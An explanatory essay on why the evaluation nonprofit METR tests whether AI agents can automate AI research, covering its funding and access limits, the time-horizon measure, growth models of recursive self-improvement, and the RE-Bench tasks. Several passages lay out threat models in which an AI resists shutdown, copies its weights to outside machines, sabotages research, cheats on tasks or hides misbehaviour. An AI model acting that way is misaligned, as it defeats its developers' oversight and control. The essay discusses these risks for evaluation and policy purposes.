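# Why METR tests whether AI can automate AI research, and what that leaves out

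## METR and the idea of automating AI research

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most advanced AI systems and publishes its findings. It works mostly with agents, which are AI models that have tools, such as a command line, and run in a loop so that they can carry on with a task without a person guiding each step. A substantial part of its research concerns these agents' ability to do AI research. Automating AI research means having AI systems design, train and test new models in place of the people AI companies employ to do it. Each generation of models could then build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. METR watches for this because it might move faster than people could respond.

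### Organisation and funding

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the organisation in 2022. It had around 35 employees in 2026, according to a profile in Business Standard, and Barnes complained that it lacked researchers to hire, not money.

METR is funded mostly by donations. The donors it names include The Audacious Project, a TED funding initiative that gave METR its first large grant, foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the British government's AI Security Institute. A contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. In the latest funding news in its *Updates*, from August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from people who work at the leading ones. It does accept free access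 to the companies' models in the form of tokens, the units used to measure and bill model use. METR uses these tokens for its evaluations and everyday engineering.

A company can decide what METR gets to see even if it pays METR nothing. When a developer keeps a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself, outsiders can test the model before release only if the developer invites them. METR lists its model evaluations on its homepage, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and labels nearly all of them as partnerships. The exceptions are models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights.

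Companies also attach conditions to METR's access. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A year later, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions and disclose where redactions mattered. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its work with companies as informal pilots and wrote that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, which it did not yet have. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026),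 access remains at the companies' discretion, so critics question whether METR can serve as a check on Anthropic. The same article notes that people in the field are closely connected. Paul Christiano, in whose research centre METR began, now sits on OpenAI's board and is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR's technical staff. METR's policy is to disclose in its company assessments any conflict of interest that it cannot remove.

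The critics' claims about what METR may publish seem well supported. It is much harder for outsiders to judge whether the dependence also influences METR's conclusions, since they cannot see the evidence either.

### From self-replication to loss of control

METR began as ARC Evals, the evaluation team of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. Its first tests examined whether a model could acquire money and computing power, copy itself onto new machines and keep running there without human help. ARC Evals tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and both fell well short of doing so.

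In September 2023 the team announced that it would leave its parent organisation. The same month it set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits in advance to stronger safeguards once its models reach a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold. Many developers have since adopted such policies. A threshold is of little use without a way to test whether a model has crossed it, so the idea created demand for the kind of work the team was doing.

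The independent organisation took the name METR on December 4, 2023. Twelve days later it offered a bounty for ideas, detailed specifications and working implementations of hard, varied tasks for testing agents. This widened its subject beyond self-replication, which is one use of a more general ability to complete long jobs alone (autonomous capability). In 2024 METR published resources for evaluating that ability across many kinds of multi-hour work. It then turned to AI research, advertising in May 2024 for machine-learning engineers to build evaluations for it. Later that year it released RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that both agents and human experts attempted.

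METR continued to study the older subject after its emphasis shifted. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max considered two dangers, AI research automation and "rogue replication". METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, divides the work into three streams: risk assessment across the industry, capabilities (autonomy and AI research automation together), and the monitoring of AI behaviour. In December 2025 METR still introduced itself as an organisation that "studies AI capabilities". By November 2026 its emphasis had shifted again, and it described its purpose as finding out whether the developers of the most advanced agents "are on track to lose control of them". That purpose includes studying what agents might do against human intentions as well as what they are able to do.

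A footnote on METR's website gives some idea of how quickly AI capabilities have advanced. The page lists things that AI systems will probably be able to do at some point. Earlier versions included finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes, but METR removed that item because AI systems can now do it.

Research automation is still a large part of METR's wider mission. METR's two largest publications of November 2026 are the assessment inside Anthropic and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports a set of tests on public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) chose those tests for their relevance to speeding up AI research.

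### The parts of AI research

"AI research" covers several kinds of work, and AI agents are better at some than others. Suppose a team suspects that a language model would learn with less computing power if its training texts came in a different order. The team first has to choose this question over others. Then it designs the experiment, deciding which orders to compare, how large a model to use, and what to hold constant. It writes and debugs the code, then runs it on the company's chips, which are scarce enough that each training run displaces a colleague's. Finally, it has to judge the result. A gain of one per cent may come from chance or a bug, and even a real gain may disappear in a model a hundred times larger.

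Code is the easiest of these to score, because a program can run it and check the output. A test can also score experiment design and the use of computing power, but only together and only by their outcome. The tester sets a goal and a hardware budget, the agent chooses how to work within them, and a program measures the final result, such as the trained model's error rate. A test can automatically score how well an agent judges a result only if the tester already knows the right verdict, perhaps because the tester planted the bug. The choice of question can't be scored this way, because nobody knows the right answer. It may take months to learn whether a direction was worth pursuing, and the team never learns what the directions it passed over would have yielded.

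The way companies train their models also favors tasks with easily checked results. Reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model's successful attempts, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the solution. It is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction. So models improve fastest at the parts of research that are easiest to test, and rising scores on automatically graded tests will tend to overstate progress on research as a whole.

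### Automation, acceleration and uplift

Automation, uplift and acceleration are three measures of AI's effect on research that are easy to confuse. In an invented example, a team's project takes twelve weeks: two of writing code, seven of waiting for training runs, and three of planning and interpretation. The team then gets an agent that writes all the code, which cuts the coding from ten working days to one. The agent has fully automated the coding. Uplift, which is how much more or how much faster a person works with AI than without it, is tenfold on the coding. The project still takes a little over ten weeks, because the training runs, planning and interpretation take as long as before. Acceleration, the increase in the pace of the work as a whole, is about 18 per cent.

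In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and the rest is unchanged, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If coding is a sixth of the work, even instant coding would speed up the whole by only 20 per cent. The formula assumes that the team keeps working in the same way, but the team might use the faster coding to run smaller and better-chosen experiments, which would shorten the seven weeks too.

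A gap of this kind appeared at Anthropic in 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees guessed, in informal polls on the company's internal chat, that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier rate. It treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because the staff had put little effort into their answers and partly because one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

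AI can also speed up research without fully automating it. If AI halved the time that each part of the invented project took, with people still in charge of every part, the team would finish in six weeks without fully automating any of the work. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) objected, among other things, that the company's argument missed the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI could do all of it, which could also contribute to the danger.

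### How METR measures ability

Most of METR's tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. An agent with unsuitable tools or too few tokens will score below its real ability, so METR first tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures caused by the set-up. A model's propensity is what it tends to do when it could act otherwise, such as whether it deceives its users or exceeds its instructions. A capability evaluation doesn't estimate how often a model will conceal a mistake, for example, because a model that is able to do so may hardly ever do it.

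Evaluators choose which abilities to test by starting from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to serious harm. In a threat model for rogue replication, an agent might obtain a copy of its own weights, find the money and machines to run them, and resist attempts to shut it down. If the agent reliably fails at a necessary step, it can't cause harm in that way for now.

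METR generally compares agents' scores with an expert baseline, the results of skilled people on the same task under the same conditions. For its time-horizon tests, it hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years of relevant experience on average. METR gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. Like new employees, they start each task without knowing the project, so someone who already knew it would probably need less time.

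METR uses these human times to compute its best-known measure, the time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. It then gives the agent six runs at each task, has people check suspicious runs for cheating, and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards failure on long ones. In simplified form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a human the time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *β* sets how steeply the curve falls and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, since the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon measures task difficulty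 rather than running time, and an agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the leading models in METR's update of November 2026, among them OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, reached a horizon of about one human working week.

That figure should be read with some caution, partly because most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates. METR built the new set because the old one had too few long tasks, and it warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours on the old set are unreliable. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about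 a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than ordinary work. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had their work judged as a whole instead of by automatic checks.

Outside statisticians have also checked the curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, so a model can extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong,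 tested how much the result depends on the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation he tried. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single model's horizon, but the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which he could not test.

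## The argument for testing AI research first

A steady trend in task length doesn't explain why METR worries about AI research more than about any other long job. The explanation lies in what METR fears most, which is that people could lose control of AI systems broadly more capable than themselves. In its statement of purpose, METR warns that "events could unfold too quickly for people to respond once danger is obvious". Faster AI research would leave less time to respond. METR gives its reasons in several documents, and together they make an argument with five premises:

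1. AI systems can take over much or all of the work of AI research.
2. AI progress would then speed up.
3. Faster progress could bring dangerous abilities before safeguards against them are ready.
4. This could happen inside a company, before the company releases anything.
5. Tests can show that it is coming early enough for people to act.

A reader could accept some of these claims and reject others. There is good evidence that companies use powerful models for research before releasing them. The claim about speed depends on quantities that nobody has measured well. It is also unclear how much warning a test can give.

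### AI in the place of researchers

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of forecasters, starts from the estimate that AI agents may match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects in under a decade if recent trends hold. Company leaders expect it sooner. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". These forecasts come from people with a product to sell, so they are weak evidence about dates but better evidence of what the companies intend. No AI company wants its models to help with biological weapons, but the leading ones openly aim to automate AI research.

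Opinion outside the companies varies more. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. *When AI Builds AI*, the workshop's report, says that some observers see the growing use of AI in the companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Faster coding is compatible with both views, so evidence about judgement is more telling, and a little of it is now available.

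*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study that compared the company's Claude models with human researchers at making research decisions. Models released in 2025 beat the researchers half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than experts. These results challenge the view that AI can only do the coding, but they are narrow. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and in the experiment Chan and colleagues describe, someone else had already written down the two ideas.

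Other results are less favourable to the models. According to the companies' own documentation, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but fail most complex debugging problems. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had found AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. AI can therefore do a large and growing part of the work, but people still do some of the most important parts.

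### From faster work to faster progress

The parts of the work that AI does not speed up limit the overall gain, as in the invented twelve-week project. If half the work becomes 8 times faster and the other half does not change, the whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8 times faster. To go five times faster, a company would have to speed up more than 80 per cent of its work.

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the lines of code its engineers merged per person per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. This number can't be put straight into the formula, which assumes that every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code. If that were true and coding had been half the job, the rest of the work would have limited engineers to twice as much research, and they would have had no use for more than twice as much code.

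One explanation for the surplus is that code can stand in for other work. A researcher might run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists often describe such partial substitution with a Cobb–Douglas function, which here makes research output the square root of the amount of code multiplied by the square root of everything else. Eight times the code then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The other explanation is that much of the new code is wordy or serves little purpose, in which case the true gain could be well below 2.8. Counting lines doesn't show which explanation is right. Both calculations cover only the researchers' own output. A company's progress also depends on its chips, so the company as a whole would speed up by less.

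### When progress speeds itself up

A gain of this size could happen once and then stop, but recursive self-improvement requires each gain to lead to the next. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI alone can keep speeding up progress, without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Their paper is close to METR's own thinking, since the lead author is an economist there and METR helped fund the work.

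A simplified version of their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If *A* doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Research effort, *R*, raises efficiency at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

where *λ* sets how much extra effort helps and *φ* sets how past discoveries affect the next ones. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *R*^*λ* × *A*^(*φ* − 1). In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found *φ* to be well below 1. A fixed number of researchers then makes slower and slower proportional progress, because good ideas become harder to find.

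AI adds a second influence. With the same chips, better algorithms produce a more capable model, so ability is *C* = *A*^*κ*. A more capable model contributes more to research even if the company hires nobody, so effort is *R* = *C*^*ρ*. Putting these into the equation makes the growth rate of efficiency proportional to

*A*^(*φ* + *λρκ* − 1)

Progress speeds itself up if *φ* + *λρκ* is greater than 1. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent. If it is 0.8, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 per cent, and the acceleration fades.

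Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but in this model it follows only if AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining ideas become harder to find. The exponents can also change over time, so a loop that sustains itself at first may later stop doing so.

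### Whether the loop is strong enough

When *φ* is below 1, the condition is equivalent to *λ*/(1 − *φ*) × *ρ* × *κ* > 1, which is easier to compare with data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the first factor, the return to research, from historical data. Efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year. That puts the return at 1, meaning that companies have had to triple their research effort to triple efficiency.

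For the other factors, they measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale the research group Epoch AI builds from the results of many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency with the same training compute adds about 7 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must be enough to triple research effort, or roughly 15 per cent more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

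The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that the staff's figure is probably too high and that research as a whole gained less than individual engineers did. They conclude that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but appeared to be getting stronger.

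This is a reasonable reading of poor data, but different inputs can reverse it. Threefold is only one of the paper's estimates of yearly efficiency growth. Another, which covers all of training and not just its first stage, is tenfold. With tenfold growth in efficiency and the same growth in effort, the requirement falls to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent that AI already seemed to contribute. An estimate of 2.5-fold for the first stage of training in the largest models raises the requirement to about 18 per cent.

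Effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on AI systems for their own research, and the 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the newest models probably helped most. The evidence is too limited to be confident either that the loop had not closed by September 2026 or that it soon would.

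### Computing power as a bottleneck

Sceptics of rapid acceleration often argue that the supply of chips will limit it. AI research is largely experimental, and experiments take up most of a company's computing power. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. If every new idea needs a test, a company that adds a thousand automated researchers but no chips will mostly have more ideas waiting to be tested. In the growth model, *ρ* then falls towards zero, because more capable AI no longer adds much to research effort.

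A related worry is that limited training compute could cap the gains from better algorithms. Algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. One study estimates gains of 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme case, ability might equal min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* measures the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms would then help only until *A* reaches *T*. After that, automated researchers could keep making discoveries, but nobody would have the chips to use them.

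The simplest reply to the first worry is that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If AI systems can tell in advance which ideas are likely to work, as some of the evidence on research decisions suggests, a company can learn more from the same chips. How much this helps is unknown. One attempt to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using changes in their relative prices, was inconclusive. The historical pattern in training may partly reflect what researchers were looking for, since companies were building ever larger models and had little reason to look for methods that work without more chips.

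Better AI also brings in revenue, which companies can use to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues expect this second, economic loop to be slower. It also depends on power supplies, investors and public consent. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, based on its work at Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the company's acceleration and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. This makes it harder to argue that a shortage of chips rules out any large gain. It is weaker evidence about future progress, because a shortage that would stop a company at five times its old pace might not be noticeable at twice that pace.

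A middle outcome seems plausible, in which AI produces a burst of progress that later slows. If the low-level code that runs a model on its chips is already 50 per cent efficient, for example, perfecting it can only double its speed. If one necessary step stays slow, even unlimited gains in the others will soon make little difference. AI could also become much better at the narrow skills that improve algorithms, without similar gains in work that is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

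### Safeguards that arrive too late

Even a burst could matter if it shortens the time available to prepare. METR notes that some economic models predict many years' worth of progress at the current rate within months, and warns of very large consequences for society and national security. In describing the same survey, METR (2025) also acknowledged that others doubt such dramatic effects. But the danger doesn't depend on the most extreme models being right or on AI doing all of the research. In his statement about METR's later assessment, McCandlish wrote that the rate of acceleration "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase".

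Speed is harmful only if safeguards fail to keep up. Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous ability is four years away and a safeguard against it is three. AI then doubles the pace of capability research, so the dangerous ability arrives in two years. It also doubles the speed of half the work on the safeguard, but the other half, perhaps long-term testing and negotiation with regulators, takes as long as before. The safeguard now takes two years and three months, so it arrives three months after the dangerous ability instead of a year before it. If AI had doubled the speed of all the work on the safeguard, the safeguard would have been ready in a year and a half, six months before the dangerous ability.

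Chan and colleagues give reasons to expect safety work to fall behind. Safety is harder to measure than capability, partly because an AI system might hide its misbehaviour, and AI is most useful where success is easy to check. Laws and institutions already take years to adapt to a new technology. Rapid progress might also lead governments into hasty measures, such as overly broad or unenforceable restrictions. Cunningham and colleagues add that a company or country with a small technical lead could turn it into a very large one.

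But Chan and colleagues point out that AI can also speed up safety and security research, and that some useful defences may be easier to automate than the attacks they guard against. AI systems that forecast when and how someone might attempt a biological attack could be worth having even if AI that can help with such an attack also arrived sooner. Similarly, an AI system that finds software flaws is useful to attackers, but defenders can use it to fix the flaws first.

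The same authors examine how automation would affect oversight, by which they mean understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. They define an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap because people freed from routine coding would have more time to review results, and AI agents leave detailed logs of their work. A company can also monitor agents continuously, which human staff would not accept.

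It could equally widen the gap. Agents produce more code and decisions than people can check, and some of their results may be hard to follow. Researchers who stop doing the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge that lets them notice errors. If a company needs far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous models may also fall to a handful of people, with few colleagues able to object.

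Which effect is larger probably depends heavily on what companies do with the time they save, and they could spend all of it on making models more capable. Chan and colleagues found little data on the question. Researchers do not know, for example, whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams, or how often human reviewers miss AI errors. METR's argument therefore shows only that harm is possible. That seems enough to justify testing, since the burden of testing is small compared with the possible damage, but it would be a weak reason to stop the research altogether.

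### Research inside the company

In January 2025, METR argued that many safety policies act too late because they concentrate on the moment when a company releases a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that testing before release makes sense for ordinary products such as cars, which mainly endanger the people who use them. But a powerful AI model can harm the public before the company releases it.

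The post describes three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights, and "pre-deployment testing does little to address harms from model theft". Employees could misuse a model the public doesn't know exists. Or the model could pursue goals nobody intended while the company was using or even training it. It might sabotage research, copy its weights to outside machines or try to win over human supporters. A developer can withdraw a released model, but training is harder to undo, because the weights can still be stolen even if nobody runs them.

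Research automation fits this description particularly well. An agent that does AI research for its developer faces none of the obstacles to rogue replication, because the developer wants the results and gives it chips, data and permission to work. Automated research could also lead to rogue replication by producing the first model able to survive on its own. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that a catastrophe by either route seemed unlikely with that model.

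This premise has the firmest support of the five. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration in 2026 were internal and unreleased, so tests of only public models would have missed them.

METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, try to forecast the abilities of future models, and secure the weights of existing models before building stronger ones. It also asked them to disclose dangerous capabilities and to protect whistleblowers better. It still considered testing before release "likely a necessary measure". But earlier testing would require companies to give outside evaluators even more access than testing at release does.

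### Tests and thresholds as a warning

A test gives useful warning only if it detects an ability some time before that ability does harm. That time could be short. If agents' time horizon doubles every four months, it takes eight months to grow from one working week to four. Evaluators who need half a year to build harder tasks would use up most of those eight months.

Chan and colleagues regard capability tests as a leading but imperfect indicator of automation. Rising scores can show that automation is getting closer, but not how close it is. Benchmarks leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as vague objectives and coordination between projects, and some of their problems may have leaked into the models' training data. In most tests the agent also works alone, whereas companies use people and AI together.

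For this reason Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, of which capability tests are only one. Several track activity inside companies, including how researchers spend their time, how much computing power goes to each activity, and which actions AI systems may take without a person's approval. Another counts how often an AI system has tried to subvert real research, for instance by sabotaging an experiment. Chan and colleagues expect the measures to work best in combination. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either trend alone. Companies would have to supply much of this information, and some of it is commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments or auditors.

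What happens after a warning depends mostly on the company's own safety policy. METR's 2023 proposal helped create these policies, and by February 2025 METR could list published ones from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. According to an analysis of twelve such policies in METR's *Featured Research*, their shared elements include capability thresholds and the security of model weights. A policy of this kind needs a list of dangerous abilities, so automated AI research could fit even if METR's proposal didn't name it. By August 2025, according to METR, developers had identified it as an ability to monitor and prepare for.

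METR advised the companies on their policies, so their agreement is not quite independent support for METR's view, but it does give METR's tests a practical use. A threshold for AI research needs different safeguards from a threshold for biological weapons. Filters that make a public chatbot refuse dangerous questions don't stop a model from improving its successor inside the company. Better security for the model's weights and closer monitoring of internal agents would be more relevant.

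It can be hard to tell when a company has reached a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data and agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but could say only that it was "plausible" that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A warning that experts can dispute after the fact may not be clear enough to make a company change course while it competes with others.

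### Practical reasons for the choice

METR's circumstances probably also influenced what it chose to test. This is an inference, and the considerations below are not part of the argument about risk.

Many of METR's staff are machine-learning researchers or engineers who use AI agents themselves, and Cunningham was a data scientist at OpenAI before METR hired him. People with this background can write realistic AI research tasks and notice when an agent has cheated. They would be less able to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a pathogen.

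The tests are also comparatively easy to run. A program can score many of the tasks, so METR can repeat them with every new model. METR can also hire software and machine-learning professionals to measure how long the tasks take people. By contrast, a realistic test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may need a laboratory and participants who can safely handle dangerous material.

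The tests are also easier to publish, because METR can describe a programming task in detail without giving anyone a recipe for a weapon. This advantage has shrunk as the work has moved inside companies. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as an effort to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", and McCandlish argued that publishing it could make the risks worse. Exact knowledge of how AI speeds up research may now be hazardous too, in a different way from weapons information.

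Finally, other organisations were already working on biology and cyberattacks. Anthropic, for instance, ran its own cyber evaluations, and METR staff contributed to STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations that initially focused on chemical and biological weapons. A small organisation could expect to add more by studying a subject that fewer people were testing. That would be a good reason for METR to specialise in AI research even if it were no more dangerous than the alternatives, so the specialisation is little evidence of how the dangers rank.

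## Research tasks tested against human experts

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) compares AI agents with human experts on small pieces of AI research. METR released it in November 2024, and the paper, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. The benchmark has seven tasks, called environments because each comes with its own machine, files and scoring program. Agents and experts work under the same conditions and try to get the best score they can within their time limit.

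If agents do much worse on RE-Bench than experts who have the same time and equipment, they probably can't take over the experts' work. But an agent could match experts on the benchmark's seven selected tasks and still fail at the rest of their job, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

### The seven environments

Every environment begins with a starting solution, a program that works but can be improved a lot. The machine has one to six H100s, which are Nvidia chips for training and running AI models. The environments differ in their tasks and in how METR scores the results.

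| Environment | Task | What METR measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Make a script that trains a language model run faster without changing the result | Running time | Logarithmic |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a fast program that computes running totals on a graphics chip | Running time | Logarithmic |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose internal word table METR has scrambled | Prediction error | Logarithmic |
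| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best design for a much larger one | Error of the chosen design, and accuracy of the forecast | Linear |
| Restricted Architecture | Build a model that fills in missing words without using division or exponentiation | Prediction error | Logarithmic |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old language model to answer questions | Share of comparisons with other models that it wins | Linear |
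| Scaffolding for Rust CodeContest | Write software around GPT-3.5 that helps it solve programming puzzles | Share of puzzles it solves | Linear |

Some of these tasks are almost pure engineering. Optimize a Kernel involves computing the running totals of a list, so 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. Any programmer can do this in a few lines, but dividing the work among thousands of small processors is hard because each total depends on the one before it. Restricted Architecture requires more invention because it prohibits division and exponentiation. Modern language models normally rely on both, so an expert has to find substitutes that still train well.

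The Scaling Law Experiment is the environment most like a decision AI companies face. A company can't afford to try several designs at full size before a large training run, so it has to extrapolate from small runs. METR hides the score in this environment, which prevents an agent from guessing until the number looks good. In the other environments, agents and experts can check their scores as they work.

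### The experts

METR recruited 61 experts through its staff's professional contacts, its own hiring process and outreach to graduate students in machine learning. They made 71 attempts of eight hours each, or about ten per environment. The experts scored above zero in 82 per cent of the attempts. In 24 per cent they matched or beat the reference solution, a strong solution that METR had ready for comparison.

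The tasks are possible but hard. Nearly one in five expert attempts produced no gain after eight hours. A typical expert also finished well short of the reference solution in that time, although reports of later models often treat matching that solution as human-level performance.

### From raw results to scores

Seconds, error rates and shares of puzzles solved can't be averaged directly, so METR converts each result to a common scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. The conversion can be linear or logarithmic.

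In an invented example, a script takes 300 seconds at the start, the reference solution takes 100, and an agent gets it down to 150. On a linear scale, the score is the share of the possible saving that the agent achieved:

(300 − 150) / (300 − 100) = 0.75

On a logarithmic scale, the score compares ratios:

ln(300/150) / ln(300/100) ≈ 0.63

The agent has made the script twice as fast, and the reference solution makes it three times as fast. On the logarithmic scale, each halving of the time earns the same credit, so going from 300 seconds to 150 earns 0.63, and so does going from 150 to 75. On the linear scale, the second halving would earn only half as much as the first, even though it is usually at least as hard.

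The choice of scale matters most for scores above 1. If another agent cut the script's running time to 50 seconds, its linear score would be 1.25 and its logarithmic score 1.63. The linear score in this example could not exceed 1.5 even if the script took no time, but a logarithmic score has no upper limit. A very good result in one environment can therefore raise a model's average a lot. For prediction error, METR first subtracts a constant, since no model can predict text perfectly, and then takes the logarithm.

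The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a real case with similar numbers. The model cut the running time in Optimize LLM Foundry from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. Google DeepMind described this as double the human baseline score. The model's script was indeed twice as fast as the reference, but the formulas above give it a score of 1.60 on the logarithmic scale and 1.23 on the linear one.

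### Sixteen short attempts or one long one

METR compares agents and people at equal total time, but it lets them divide that time differently. An agent with eight hours may make one long attempt, or it may make sixteen half-hour attempts, starting afresh each time, and keep only the highest score. This method is called best-of-*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts.

The method favours agents because their results vary so much. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents' solutions scored close to zero, but that agents occasionally came up with a very successful approach. Suppose an agent has a one in ten chance of scoring 1.2 on each attempt and otherwise scores 0. Its average score is 0.12, but the chance that at least one of sixteen attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81 per cent, so its expected best score is about 0.98. An expert who reliably scored 0.8 in eight hours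 would beat nine out of ten of the agent's attempts but usually lose to the best of sixteen.

People can't use their time this way. An expert who had to start again every half hour, with no memory of the previous attempt, might do little more than read the instructions. For budgets longer than eight hours, METR applies best-of-*k* to people too, taking the best result from several experts who worked separately.

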